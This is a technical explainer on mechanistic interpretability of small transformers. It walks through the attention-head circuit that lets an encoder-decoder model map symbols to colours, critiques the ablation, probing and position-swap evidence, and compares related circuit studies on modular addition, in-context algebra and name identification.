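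Six heads outside the table are also involved: Enc-self-0.7 and 1.4, and Dec-cross-0.0, 0.3, 1.1 and 1.3. Tang and colleagues describe each of these as similar to one of the heads in the table. They left them out because they were looking for what they call a minimal sufficient circuit, one that can account for the behaviour on its own and in which each head has a unique role. Their account therefore includes 12 of the model's 48 heads, none of them among the decoder's 16 self-attention heads.

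### How two positions give a place

The two retrieval heads supply the information needed to work out a symbol's index-on-LHS, its place on the left-hand side of the definition. Let $p_{\text{sym}}$ be the position of the symbol that stands for a colour, and $p_{\text{fun}}$ the position of the function symbol in the same definition. Since the function symbol always comes second, the difference

$$d = p_{\text{sym}} - p_{\text{fun}}$$

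is −1 if the symbol comes first and +1 if it comes third.

The B, S and D in B S D are tokens 17, 18 and 19 of the prompt. For pink, the difference is 19 − 18 = +1, so pink belongs to the third place. For blue, it is 17 − 18 = −1, so blue belongs to the first. The right-hand side, pink blue pink, therefore gives +1, −1, +1, or third, first, third.

Two invented episodes in the same format show that neither position is enough alone. In the first, a two-argument question and four colour definitions fill the first 20 tokens, so the function definition starts at token 21. In the second, a two-argument question, three colour definitions and a short one-argument function come first, so the next definition starts at token 23.

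| Definition | Symbol's position | Function symbol's position | Difference | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| running episode, symbol D | 19 | 18 | +1 | third |
| running episode, symbol B | 17 | 18 | −1 | first |
| starts at token 21, second argument | 23 | 22 | +1 | third |
| starts at token 23, first argument | 23 | 24 | −1 | first |

In the last two rows the symbol is at position 23, but it comes third in one definition and first in the other. In the first two rows the function symbol is at position 18, so its position can't distinguish D from B.

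The keep-only-one-head mode was a poor fit for the Q-circuit because the Primitive-Retrieval Head and the Function-Retrieval Head each look nearly useless without the other. Suppose the function symbol's average position across episodes is 25. If only the Primitive-Retrieval Head stays intact, the model has to compare each symbol's position with this average. The difference is 19 − 25 = −6 for D and −8 for B, so both symbols appear to come before the function symbol. If only the Function-Retrieval Head stays intact, all three colours on the right-hand side carry the same number, 18. Removing either head while the other encoder heads stay intact lowers the Output Head's attention accuracy, so the ablate-only-one-head mode finds both.

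The K-circuit doesn't have this problem, because a question symbol's absolute position already gives its place in the question. A single chain of heads can therefore carry the whole index.

Another example, from the preprint by Tang and colleagues, helps check the calculation. The question is B S A, and the definition is A S B=blue red, where A stands for red and B for blue. The definition starts at token 13, so S is at 14 and B at 15. Blue gives 15 − 14 = +1 and red gives 13 − 14 = −1, which correspond to the third and first symbols of the question. These are A and B, so the answer is red blue, whereas copying the right-hand side would give blue red. The calculation works even though the function and the definition's starting token differ from those in the running episode.

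The same arithmetic may explain why the model fails when the function symbol moves to the front. In S A B, the arguments are at positions +1 and +2 relative to the function symbol. The model has learned to treat +1 as "third", which is now wrong for the first argument, and +2 never occurred in training. The reported chance-level performance fits this explanation, but many other mechanisms would also fail on an unfamiliar format.

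The article's text presents the comparison of positions as a hypothesis about why the colours retrieve both pieces of information. The caption of the journal version's diagram is worded less cautiously and attributes the subtraction to the RHS-Scanner Head, but this doesn't establish that the model actually subtracts.

### Unbind, rebind and produce

Tang and colleagues summarize the whole algorithm in three steps:

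1. **Unbind:** the model translates the function's output from colours into places on the left-hand side. The two retrieval heads do this.
2. **Rebind:** it attaches the question's symbols, and through them their colours, to places. The Question-Broadcast Head and the Primitive-Pairing Head do this.
3. **Produce:** it goes through the function's places in order and outputs the colour attached to each. The RHS-Scanner Head and the Output Head do this.

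These steps are in logical order, not the order in which the model runs them. The preprint describes five steps instead of three and begins with the Question-Broadcast Head. That head runs before the others because it is in the encoder's first layer, while the Primitive-Pairing Head and both retrieval heads run in parallel in the second. Unbinding and rebinding therefore finish in a single pass over the prompt. Only the last step repeats, once for each colour of the answer.

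In the running episode, the Question-Broadcast Head first links the symbols in the support set to the question. The A at position 5 attends to the A at position 1 and receives "first". The Bs at positions 9 and 17 both attend to the B at position 3 and receive "third". D doesn't occur in the question, so it receives no place.

In the second layer, the Primitive-Pairing Head passes these places on to the colours. The red at position 7 receives "first" from A, and the blue at position 11 receives "third" from B. Meanwhile, the retrieval heads give each colour on the right-hand side its two positions: 19 and 18 for the pinks at positions 21 and 23, and 17 and 18 for the blue at 22.

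The decoder then writes the answer:

| Decoder input | Colour that the RHS-Scanner Head reads | Difference | Place | Colour that the Output Head finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | pink, position 21 | 19 − 18 = +1 | third | blue, position 11 |
| blue | blue, position 22 | 17 − 18 = −1 | first | red, position 7 |
| red | pink, position 23 | 19 − 18 = +1 | third | blue, position 11 |

The answer is blue red blue, as it should be.

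The match in the last column can be written as an idealized attention formula. Let $\sigma_i$ be the place that the function calls for at output step $i$, and $\pi_t$ the place in the question of the symbol behind colour token $t$. The attention weight is then

$$A_{i,t} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q(\sigma_i) \cdot k(\pi_t)}{\sqrt{16}}\right),$$

where $q$ and $k$ are the query and key vectors that encode a place. The circuit works if $q(\sigma_i) \cdot k(\pi_t)$ is large when the two places agree and small otherwise. It also has to be small for colours like the pink at position 15, whose symbol isn't in the question.

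This differs slightly from the preprint's pseudocode, which looks up the symbol at each place and then that symbol's colour. In the circuit, the encoder has already attached the places to the colours, so the decoder can look up the colour directly from the place.

The blue at position 22 has to carry two different places, because its symbol, B, comes first in the definition but third in the question. The RHS-Scanner Head needs "first" and the Output Head's keys need "third". According to Tang and colleagues, the heads avoid using the wrong one by reading different parts of the residual stream at that position.

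On this account, the colours already written should matter little. To write the second colour, the decoder needs the position vector that marks the position as second, but it doesn't need the information that the previous colour was blue. This would explain why the search found no self-attention heads in the decoder. It also suggests that if someone replaced the first colour of the answer with a wrong one, the model should still write the remaining colours correctly. Tang and colleagues don't report this test.

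### Steps that no named head explains

The forward run depends on each head attending to the right token. This is easy to explain for some heads. The Question-Broadcast Head matches identical symbols, and the Function-Retrieval Head attends to a symbol just before an adjacent pair of landmarks, or at least somewhere near the equals sign. The Primitive-Retrieval Head is harder to explain, because the pink at position 21 must select D rather than B.

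The link between pink and D has to come from the entry D=pink at positions 13 to 15, because D could be green in the next episode and the distance between a colour and its symbol varies. The three colours on the right-hand side are 2, 5 and 4 tokens away from their symbols. Some information must therefore have moved between positions before the second layer. Only attention heads can move it, because MLPs work on each position separately. The Question-Broadcast Head can't be responsible, because D isn't in the question.

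Two first-layer heads would be enough in principle. One could mark the D at position 19 with the position of the earlier D, 13, and the other could mark the pink at position 21 with the position of the earlier pink, 15. A second-layer head could then attend from pink to the symbol whose mark is 2 lower. By the same rule, it would attend from the blue at position 22 (mark 11) to the B at position 17 (mark 9). This is only one possible solution, and none of the named heads does either kind of marking. The circuit is therefore missing at least one component that the model must have.

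It is also unclear how the model chooses between functions. The running episode has only one definition, but real episodes have two to four, and the model must follow the one whose symbol appears in the question. Tang and colleagues illustrate the RHS-Scanner Head with an example in which the start marker attends to purple, red and yellow, the first colours of three right-hand sides. The next position attends to red, purple and red, their second colours.

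If the head gave equal weight to all three definitions, it would mix their places. For example, if the relevant definition indicates the third place (+1) and the other two indicate the first (−1), the average difference is (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3, which wrongly indicates the first place. With weight $w$ on the relevant definition, the average is $w - (1 - w)$, which has the right sign only when $w$ is above one half.

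The heads already named could solve this. The Question-Broadcast Head attends from all symbols in the support set, including function symbols, to their copies in the question. The S at position 18 can therefore receive the information that S appears in the question, and the Function-Retrieval Head could pass this on to the colours on the right-hand side. The RHS-Scanner Head could then attend more to those colours. But this would work through the RHS-Scanner Head's keys, and the search covered only its values. It would also give the Function-Retrieval Head a second role, in addition to supplying the position of S.

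The account also doesn't explain how the model stops. According to Tang and colleagues, the last step repeats until the right-hand side is complete. In the running episode, the prompt's end marker follows the last pink, so the model could copy it. When another definition follows, the next token is a bar, and the model has to turn that into an end marker. The Output Head's attention is also less reliable after the third output token, so other heads probably contribute more at the end of longer answers.

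These omissions are consistent with the results of the search, because path patching holds most of the network fixed. A test of what reaches the RHS-Scanner Head through its values can leave that head's attention unchanged from the clean run. The test can then identify the heads that supply the places but miss those that direct the scanner to the right definition.

### Tracing the index from head to head

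Path patching located the route, but the claim that it carries positions needs separate evidence. Tang and colleagues looked for the position index in the vectors. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, then plotted the vectors along the two leading directions and coloured each point by the index it should carry.

For the K-circuit, they plotted activations at three stages: the Question-Broadcast Head's output at the symbols in the support set, the Primitive-Pairing Head's output at the colours, and the Output Head's keys at the colours. In a prompt that starts `A S B | A=red | B=blue`, the points for A and red are labelled "first" and the points for B and blue are labelled "third". At all three stages, points with the same label formed clear clusters.

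The analysis chooses its directions without using the labels, so the clusters are more convincing than they would be in a plot fitted to separate the two groups. They mean that the index accounts for a substantial part of the variation among these vectors. They don't show where the index came from or whether later components use it.

For that, Tang and colleagues removed heads and checked whether the clusters survived further along the circuit:

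| Heads removed | Where they looked for clusters | Index | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enc-self-0.5 with 0.7 | output of the Primitive-Pairing Head | in question | clusters obliterated |
| Enc-self-1.1 with 1.0 | keys of the Output Head | in question | clusters disrupted |
| Enc-self-1.0 or 1.2, one at a time | output of the RHS-Scanner Head | on LHS | clusters disrupted |
| Dec-cross-0.6 with 0.0 and 0.3 | queries of the Output Head | on LHS | clusters eliminated |

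In three of the four rows, the ablation removes the named head together with others that behave similarly. The results therefore show that each group is necessary for the index to reach the next stage, but not that the named head itself is necessary. The path patching scores are the evidence that the Question-Broadcast Head matters more than Enc-self-0.7.

Removing the Question-Broadcast Head from the whole model could also have made the clusters vanish by changing where the Primitive-Pairing Head attends. The chained test makes this less of a concern because it measured what passes through the Primitive-Pairing Head's values.

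Enc-self-1.0 appears in both the K-circuit and the Q-circuit. It is the Primitive-Retrieval Head of the Q-circuit, and Tang and colleagues also removed it along with the Primitive-Pairing Head. In the running episode, when the blue at position 22 attends to the B at position 17, it can copy B's position, which the Q-circuit needs. In the same step it can copy "third", which B carries from the Question-Broadcast Head and which the K-circuit needs. Removing the head is still a valid test of the keys, because the keys depend only on the encoder and not on the decoder's queries. But the K-circuit and Q-circuit are better described as two flows of information than as two separate sets of heads.

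For the index-on-LHS, the labels depend on the colour that the RHS-Scanner Head attends to. In the running episode, the start marker is labelled "third" because it attends to the first pink, whose symbol D comes third in the definition. The decoder's next position, which holds blue, is labelled "first".

Removing either retrieval head alone disrupted the clusters in the RHS-Scanner Head's output, as expected if the model needs both positions. Enc-self-1.4, which is similar to the Primitive-Retrieval Head but weaker, evidently could not make up for the loss. When Tang and colleagues ablated every encoder head except the two retrieval heads, the index was still present in the RHS-Scanner Head's output and reached the Output Head's queries. They conclude that the two heads are necessary and sufficient for the index.

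The second half of this conclusion depends on what "all other encoder heads" means. If the ablation had removed the first layer's heads from the entire model, the pink at position 21 could not have received the information that it belongs to D, and the index should have disappeared. The result is easier to understand if the ablation replaced only the other heads' direct inputs to the RHS-Scanner Head and left the retrieval heads' attention intact, as in the keep-only-one-head tests. In that case, the two heads are sufficient to supply the index, provided that the rest of the encoder has already determined where they attend.

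### What the R² scores measure

Alongside the plots, Tang and colleagues give an $R^2$ score for how strongly the vectors encode the index. The text describes the results in words such as "clear clustering", and the scores appear only with the plots. Readers need to know which variable the regression predicts to interpret the scores, but the appendix is ambiguous about this.

Tang and colleagues probably predict the activations from the index in their regression. Their appendix describes regressing the index "onto" the activations, which would normally mean the reverse, but it then says that a score of 1 means the index fully explains the variance in the activations. The captions also define the score as the percentage of total variance that the index accounts for.

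In that direction, the best linear prediction for each vector is the average of all vectors with the same index. If $y_i$ is a vector, $\bar y_{g(i)}$ the average for its index and $\bar y$ the average of all vectors, the score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \bar y_{g(i)} \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \bar y \rVert^2}.$$

$R^2$ can differ greatly depending on which variable is predicted from which. Suppose a head writes two numbers. The first is +1 for "first" and −1 for "third". The second is +2 or −2 depending on something unrelated, and all four combinations are equally common. Predicting the two numbers from the index gives an $R^2$ of 0.2, because the total variance is 1 + 4 = 5 and the index explains 1 of it. Predicting the index from the two numbers gives an $R^2$ of 1, because the first number determines the index.

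Under the likely reading, a high score for the intact model means that the vectors vary mostly with the index, which is a stronger result than the index merely being recoverable from them. But a low score after an ablation is less conclusive. In the example, dividing the first number by 10 would reduce the variance due to the index to 0.01 and the score to about 0.002. The clusters would disappear from the plot, but a later head could still recover the index perfectly from the small number that remains.

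An ablation can therefore eliminate the clusters without eliminating the information. To test whether the information is gone, one could train a linear classifier to predict the index from the ablated vectors and test it on new episodes. If it did no better than chance, at least no linear trace of the index would be left. The appendix also doesn't specify whether the scores use the full vectors or only the two plotted directions. If they use only those two, a small signal could even more easily go unnoticed.

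## Tests of the circuit by swapped positions, probes and a second model

The clusters that Tang and colleagues found show that the vectors contain an index, and the ablations show which heads put it there. Neither result shows that the Output Head uses the index to choose a colour. To test that, the researchers changed the index and predicted which colour the head would attend to instead.

### Information that a network holds but doesn't use

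A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. If it succeeds on new inputs, the property is decodable. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) has a minimal example of a decodable property that does nothing. A network receives three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and computes

$$h_1 = i + j, \qquad h_2 = i + j + k, \qquad h_3 = k, \qquad \text{output} = h_2.$$

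For the input 3, 4, 2, the three units hold 7, 9 and 2, and the output is 9. The first and third units have an output weight of zero, so setting them to any other value would leave the output at 9. The network therefore doesn't produce its output by adding the first two numbers and then adding the third to their sum, even though a probe can read $i + j$ perfectly from the first unit and $k$ from the third.

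*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that sentence representations can encode linguistic properties that the main task doesn't require. A probe may also succeed by picking up something correlated with the property. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that word frequency correlates with part of speech. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) therefore tests how information influences behaviour by removing what a probe has found and measuring the change. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the task depends on the information.

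The closest comparison to the colour task is *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026). Sharma and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer to predict closing brackets. Probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested and how far apart two tokens were in the nesting structure. Removing the depth directions or a few distance directions from the residual stream had little effect on accuracy, although removing the same number of random directions lowered it substantially. But when the researchers stopped the second layer's head from attending to the matching opening bracket, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blocking a random connection lowered it by only 0.014.

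By intervening on the head's queries and keys, they also found that depth and distance help determine where it attends, even though removing them from the residual stream had little effect. So an intervention made at the wrong point can miss information that the model uses. Tang and colleagues intervened on the route to the Output Head's keys and measured that head's attention, which is where, by their account, the model uses the index.

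### Swapping two positions

Swapping two position marks tests the circuit more specifically than an ablation does, because many wrong accounts of the circuit would also lead us to expect worse performance after an ablation. In the running episode, the function calls for the places third, first, third, with red marked "first" and blue marked "third". If the Output Head matches places, exchanging the two marks should make it choose the other colour at every step.

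Tang and colleagues made the exchange in the values of the Question-Broadcast Head, the first head in the K-circuit. This head is in the encoder's first layer, so its input at each position is still just a token vector plus a position vector. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the vectors for the two symbols and $p_1$ and $p_3$ those for their positions. Leaving out LayerNorm, the edit is

$$(e_A + p_1)W_V \to (e_A + p_3)W_V, \qquad (e_B + p_3)W_V \to (e_B + p_1)W_V.$$

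The head's queries and keys stay the same, so every A in the support set still attends to the A in the question. The head now copies "third" from there, and the Primitive-Pairing Head passes this on to red. Blue receives "first" in the same way.

| Step | Place in the query | Normal match | Predicted match after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | third | blue | red |
| 2 | first | red | blue |
| 3 | third | blue | red |

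The researchers froze the Q-circuit during the swap. Otherwise the swapped position information could also have reached the queries, because the retrieval heads copy from symbols that have already received information from the question. With the queries fixed, any change in the Output Head's attention must come from its keys.

The attention moved as predicted, from the colour that was originally correct to the one that had received its position. As a control, Tang and colleagues shuffled the position vectors at random, which did not produce the systematic shift. This makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of the positions would have had the same effect. The control would be more convincing with details of the shuffle, because a random position may be one that a question symbol never occupies. In that case, the shuffle differs from the swap both because it doesn't favour the other colour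 and because it gives the model unfamiliar input. Repeating the swap in a head outside the circuit would separate these two differences.

The experiment is good evidence that the Output Head uses the index-in-question, but weaker evidence for another claim in the journal version, that the model relies on "disentangled" representations of position and identity. The two are separable by construction at the point of the swap, because the head's input is their sum. The swap does show that changing only the position part is enough to redirect the attention, so the later heads have preserved that part in a usable form.

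The Q-circuit was not edited in the same way. Swapping the positions that the Primitive-Retrieval Head copies from B and D in `B S D` should turn third, first, third into first, third, first, and produce the same wrong answer, red blue red. The evidence that the Output Head uses the index-on-LHS therefore consists of the path patching results, the clusters and the ablations.

### What full control would have done to accuracy

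The preprint reports only the shift in attention and interprets it as confirmation that the search had found the sufficient pathways, though it notes that the swap didn't completely control the predicted tokens. The journal version also reports that accuracy fell from 94% to 76%, and that the logits of the originally correct tokens went down while those of the swapped tokens went up. Random shuffles did not reproduce this pattern either.

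Tang and colleagues describe 76% as above chance but far below the original performance. But chance is the wrong comparison for a directed edit. If the swap fully controlled the output, the $i$-th colour of a two-argument answer would become

$$y'_i = c(q_{4-\sigma_i}),$$

since $4 - \sigma_i$ turns 1 into 3 and 3 into 1. As long as the two arguments have different colours, every colour in the answer would be wrong and accuracy on whole answers would be 0%. A model that knew the right length and guessed between the two colours at each step would do better, with about 12% of answers right on average over lengths 2 to 5. (If the accuracy figure counts individual tokens, a correct end marker would keep it above zero even under full control.)

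Questions with one argument, such as `A S`, complicate the comparison because they have no second argument to swap with, so a correct answer should stay correct. Tang and colleagues don't say whether the 76% includes such questions or how common they are. The starting figure of 94% equals the model's accuracy on the whole test set, which suggests but doesn't prove that they included every episode.

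The share of two-argument questions makes a large difference. Call it $a$, and suppose that both kinds of question had an accuracy of 94% before the swap and that one-argument answers didn't change. The accuracy on two-argument questions after the swap is then

$$x = \frac{0.76 - 0.94(1 - a)}{a} = 0.94 - \frac{0.18}{a}.$$

| Share of two-argument questions | Their accuracy after the swap |
|---|---|
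| 100% | 76% |
| 75% | 70% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 25% | 22% |
| 19% | 0% |

The result would show full control only if about four fifths of the questions had one argument. If the questions were evenly split between one and two arguments, the swap would have spoiled 38% of the correct two-argument answers, twice the proportion in the raw figures. A separate score for two-argument questions would remove the uncertainty.

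Accuracy doesn't distinguish the predicted wrong answer from other wrong answers. The best single measure for this experiment would be the share of episodes in which the model wrote the swapped answer, such as red blue red. The logits moved in the predicted direction, but Tang and colleagues don't report how often they moved far enough to produce that answer.

### Whether parallel heads explain the partial effect

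Tang and colleagues attribute the incomplete effect to Dec-cross-1.1 and Dec-cross-1.3, which also contribute to the logits. Suppose the Output Head adds 4 to the logit of the colour it attends to, and the other two heads still attend to the correct colour, blue, and together add 3 to its logit. After the swap, red leads blue by 4 to 3, and the answer changes to red. If the other two heads add 5 instead, the answer stays blue, but its lead over red shrinks from 9 to 1.

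This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why those two heads would still attend to the correct colour. Like the Output Head, they take their keys from the encoder's output. If the swapped positions had spread through the whole model and all three heads match positions in the same way, the swap should have redirected all of them.

The explanation works if the edit reached only the Output Head's keys, as in path patching, because the other heads would then have received normal input. It could also work if those other heads depend on Enc-self-0.7, which resembles the Question-Broadcast Head and kept its normal values. But the Primitive-Pairing Head could pass those correct positions on to the Output Head too, which would leave unexplained why only the Output Head followed the false ones. Tang and colleagues don't describe how far the edit spread, so it is hard to choose between these possibilities.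 A direct test would be to apply the swap to Enc-self-0.5 and 0.7 together and record the attention of all three decoder heads.

Even with an even split between the two kinds of question, about 62% of the two-argument answers that had been right stayed right, which limits the Output Head's importance however the model produced them. If the head's attention moved fully to the wrong colour in these cases, the rest of the model must have outweighed the component with the largest direct contribution. If the attention moved only partly, the rest of the model had less to overcome, because the head would still have given the correct colour some support.

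The swap nevertheless did more damage than removing a head. Giving one head false positions lowered performance by 18 percentage points, whereas no single removal lowered it significantly. This would make sense if other heads carry the same information. They could then supply the right position when one head is removed, but a head carrying the wrong position would compete with them. The drop is also evidence that the model uses the Question-Broadcast Head's output.

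### Probes for the function itself

The circuit applies a function one place at a time, so it doesn't need a single vector that represents "third, first, third". Large language models seem to have such vectors for some tasks. In *Function vectors in large language models* (2023), Todd and colleagues identified activations that represent abstract transformations. Tang and colleagues looked for the equivalent in their model by training linear probes to identify the function, using the full validation set and all residual streams and attention outputs at every token position. Accuracy stayed at chance, and they concluded that the model stores no explicit function vector.

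The probes' labels were presumably the 64 forms that a function can take. They can't have been the function's symbol, because the encoder's input at position 2 is the vector for that symbol plus a fixed position vector, and a linear probe would identify S there immediately.

On that reading, a result of exactly chance is lower than the circuit predicts. At the start marker, the Output Head's query encodes the first place that the function calls for, and the clusters show that this place is easy to read. Knowing that it is "third" rules out half of the two-argument forms, so a good probe there should do somewhat better than chance.

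The probes may have failed on new episodes because they had too little training data. If the validation set is the 2,000 test episodes, there are about 31 examples for each form, while a linear probe on the residual stream has to fit 128 weights per form. Such a probe can easily fail on new episodes even when the residual stream contains the information. Training the same kind of probe on the same number of examples, but to predict something the model certainly encodes, would help test this explanation.

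The null result is also compatible with the model representing the rule. According to the circuit, the encoder spreads the rule over the colours on the right-hand side, with one place at each, so a probe that reads a single position can recover only one place. A probe that read all these colours together should recover the whole rule. The experiment therefore supports the claim that no single position holds an easily readable summary of the function, which fits the circuit well.

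A weak probe result also does not show that an activation plays no role. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts objects. They took an object's middle-layer activation from an image with two objects and copied it into an image with only that object. The model's count changed from 1 to 2, although probes could recover the count only poorly from such activations. In the last layers, probe accuracy was above 90%, but patching had no effect. For the colour model, the corresponding test would insert activations from an episode with a different function and check whether the order of the colours changes.

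Later work on language models suggests that function vectors and similar circuits can coexist. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, traced a three-stage circuit of abstraction, induction and retrieval in three families of models that apply abstract rules to arbitrary tokens. Copying activations from prompts with more examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56% on prompts with no examples and from 17% to 88% on prompts with one. Copying activations from the induction stage worked even between prompts with no shared tokens, so the information they carried was not tied to particular symbols. Injecting function vectors into prompts without examples also raised accuracy.

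Tang and colleagues suggest that their model might differ because every part of the answer is in the prompt, so it can read the rule from an example and copy. A model needs a stored transformation when the answer is not in the prompt, as in arithmetic. They expect larger models to do both. A network could in principle have learned a vector for each of the colour task's few forms, since these recur throughout training. If the null result holds up, training led this network to copy instead.

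### A second model with more arguments

All of these experiments used one trained network. For the journal version, Tang and colleagues trained a second network with different dimensions on a larger version of the task and searched for the circuit again.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder layers | 2 each | 3 each |
| Heads per attention block | 8 | 4 |
| Attention heads in total | 48 | 36 |
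| Arguments per function | up to 2 | up to 5 |
| Longest output | 5 tokens | 16 tokens |
| Test accuracy | 94% | 96.0% |

The researchers found all the key roles again in the second model, but a single head served as both the Primitive-Pairing Head and the Primitive-Retrieval Head. They suggest this is because the two functions are similar and each layer has fewer heads. This explanation is reasonable, since both heads attend from a colour to the symbol that stands for it, and the Primitive-Retrieval Head in the first model already seemed to contribute to the K-circuit as well. The merger suggests that the roles describe the shared mechanism better than the list of heads does.

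The second model also answers an objection to the first, which had almost certainly seen every form of function in training, although Tang and colleagues don't present it that way. For the second model, five arguments and an output of 16 colours allow $5^{16}$ possible sequences of places, or about 150 billion. No training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of these, so most of the longest functions with many arguments in the test set must have been new. A circuit that reads one place at a time can handle a new sequence as easily as a familiar one, so the account predicts the high accuracy that the model achieved.

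Comparing positions is also harder in the larger task. With two arguments, the model only has to determine whether a symbol comes before or after the function symbol, but with five it also needs the distance between them. The article doesn't show how the second model computes this distance, and it reports the swap and the probes only for the first model.

Two networks are a small sample, and these two differ in both architecture and data. Networks that differ only in their random starting weights can also arrive at different solutions. In a second task, on subject-verb agreement, Sharma and colleagues trained four copies of the same small transformer, and all four reached over 99% accuracy. Blocking attention from the verb to its subject reduced three copies to chance but not the fourth. Training several copies of the colour model would show how often the same division of labour appears.

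### Moving the function symbol

The model's accuracy drops to chance when the function symbol moves to the front, so that `A S B` becomes `S A B`. This is the clearest limit on what the model learned. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model always treats the symbol in second place as the function symbol.

The paper doesn't define chance here or specify whether the definitions in the support set changed along with the question. The circuit makes different predictions for these two cases, though the right answer in the running episode remains blue red blue in both.

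| What changes | Places read from the definition | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| the question only | third, first, third | blue, unclear, blue |
| the question and the definition | unclear, third, unclear | unclear, blue, unclear |

If only the question changes, B is still third and blue should still match. A is now second, a position no argument had in training, so the model has no learned match for red. If the definition changes too, the model should treat B's new distance from S, +1, as "third" and output blue where red is correct. It also has no learned position for D, which is now at +2. Analyzing the errors at each step would therefore test the circuit much more precisely than the overall score does.

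The failure also shows that the model identifies the function by its position. In `S A B`, a reader can still work out that S is the function, because the support set gives colours for A and B but not for S. Training did not require the model to learn this, since the second symbol was the function in every episode. The journal version's claim that the circuit applies a general rule "across an entire family of functions" is therefore true only of functions written in that layout. Training on episodes where the function symbol can appear in any position would show whether the same heads can learn to find it or the model needs a different circuit.

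## The same methods on other small transformers

In the colour task, the Output Head uses a symbol's position in the question as a pointer to the colour it selects. Other researchers have analysed small transformers that must also read facts from a prompt and combine them in new ways. They used activation patching, direct logit attribution, pruning or direct inspection of the weights, and the circuits they found rely on position to very different degrees.

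### Matching by identity and adding in an MLP

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a transformer to add two numbers modulo 59. The prompt gives each number either directly or through a variable. For example, in `b 17 + b 19 =`, b stands for 17, so the answer is 17 + 19 = 36. Real prompts also contain padding and other assignments. The model has two layers with one attention head each, a single MLP after the second head, and no LayerNorm.

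Training left out about 30% of all pairs of numbers, in every form, and also kept certain variables out of one of the two places in the sum. The trained model got 99.4% of the unseen pairs right, and 99.6% of the sums with a variable in a new place. (The paper is inconsistent about the second restriction. Its setup bars b from the first place, but its analysis of training describes b as missing from the second.)

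In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable just before it, so 17 receives the label "b". The equals sign attends to the two operands and also receives "b". In the second layer, the equals sign matches its "b" with the label on 17 and copies the number, and it copies 19 directly. The MLP then adds the two. The colour model is similar in that its Primitive-Pairing Head also attaches a label to a value so that a later head can look the value up. However, its label is a position in the question rather than the name of a variable.

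The best evidence for the last step comes from running it separately. If $OV(a)$ is what the second head writes when it copies the number $a$, the isolated circuit is

$$W_U\,\text{MLP}\big(OV(a) + OV(b)\big).$$

It gives the right sum for 99.94% of pairs, or all but two of 3,481. Exoo and colleagues also claim that the same MLP handles both direct and indirect inputs. They compared the vectors that enter the MLP in prompts with the same underlying sum, such as 3 + 4 written with numbers and with variables, and found them very similar, which is good but indirect evidence. A more direct test would copy the vector from `+ 3 4 =` into a prompt whose variables stand for 5 and 6, and check whether the model now answers 7.

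The detailed analysis covers one training run, but a second run went through similar phases. In both, the model learned to add before it learned to look up variables. It needed at least a quarter of all number pairs in training to generalize to the rest, and sums of two variables had to be at least a fifth as common as sums of two plain numbers.

### Promoting two candidates and suppressing one

*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) uses letters whose meanings change from prompt to prompt. Each prompt lists up to 200 facts such as `kc=f`, taken from finite groups, which are sets with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. A four-layer transformer therefore has to infer each product from the other facts in the prompt.

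Todd and colleagues looked for the heads that copy answers by patching each head's output from a prompt that already contained the answer into one where copying was impossible. Patching head 3.6, in the last layer, raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head raised it by more than 0.08. Head 3.6 also copies from reversed facts, using `ck=f` to answer `kc=`, with an average effect of 0.48. Copying from reversed facts fails in groups where order matters, but more than 97% of the time the head still promotes whichever token it attends to.

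Head 3.6 has a different role when one of the two letters is the identity element, which leaves every other element unchanged. If d is the identity, the answer to `dp=` is p. Head 3.1 raises the logits of both d and p, and head 3.6 lowers the logit of d. A researcher who studied only copyable prompts would have called head 3.6 a copying head and missed this role.

The model can also find an answer by elimination. Suppose a group has the elements k, m and r, and the prompt contains `mk=m` and `rm=k`. The answer to `mm=` can't be m, because m times k is already m, and it can't be k, because r times m is already k, so it must be r. Todd and colleagues trained two 16-dimensional subspaces of the last attention layer's output, one to represent the group's members and the other to represent the eliminated answers. Swapping the activations in the first subspace between prompts produced the predicted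 answer 99.8% of the time. Since they optimized the subspace for this effect, the result is weaker evidence than it would be from a subspace chosen in advance.

The main doubt is how much of the model's behaviour these mechanisms explain. On prompts without a fact to copy, identity recognition and elimination could solve 67.8% of cases, averaged over prompt lengths, while the model solved 87.3%. Todd and colleagues attribute most of the difference to another algorithm, which chains facts together. But the model scored only about 60% on prompts designed to require chaining, and their causal experiments did not test that algorithm. At least 19.5 percentage points of the model's accuracy therefore lack a tested explanation.

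A much smaller network shows a similar split between raising two candidates and separating them. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) reduces the name task to sequences like "John Mary John", after which the model should output the name that occurs only once. The model has no MLPs and an eight-dimensional residual stream. With one layer and one head, it gives each of the two names a probability of about 0.5, but with two heads it gets every sequence right.

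Adhikari projected each head's output onto the directions for the two names, which is a form of direct logit attribution. One head mostly raises the logits of both names, which lifts them above the other four in the vocabulary. The other head raises the logit of the correct name and lowers that of the wrong one.

This is far simpler than the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, but the task is also far easier. It has only 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the model learned a rule it could apply to new cases.

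Adhikari also trained a version with two layers of one head each, then subtracted the first layer's output from the second head's query, key and value inputs, one at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100% for the queries, 93% for the values and 27% for the keys, yet the abstract says that the layers interact mainly through queries and keys. The drop for the queries is also suspiciously large, because a model that lacked only the information about which name was repeated could still be right half the time by picking one of the two at random. An accuracy near zero suggests that the ablation also gave the head misleading input.

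### Position, token identity and MLPs

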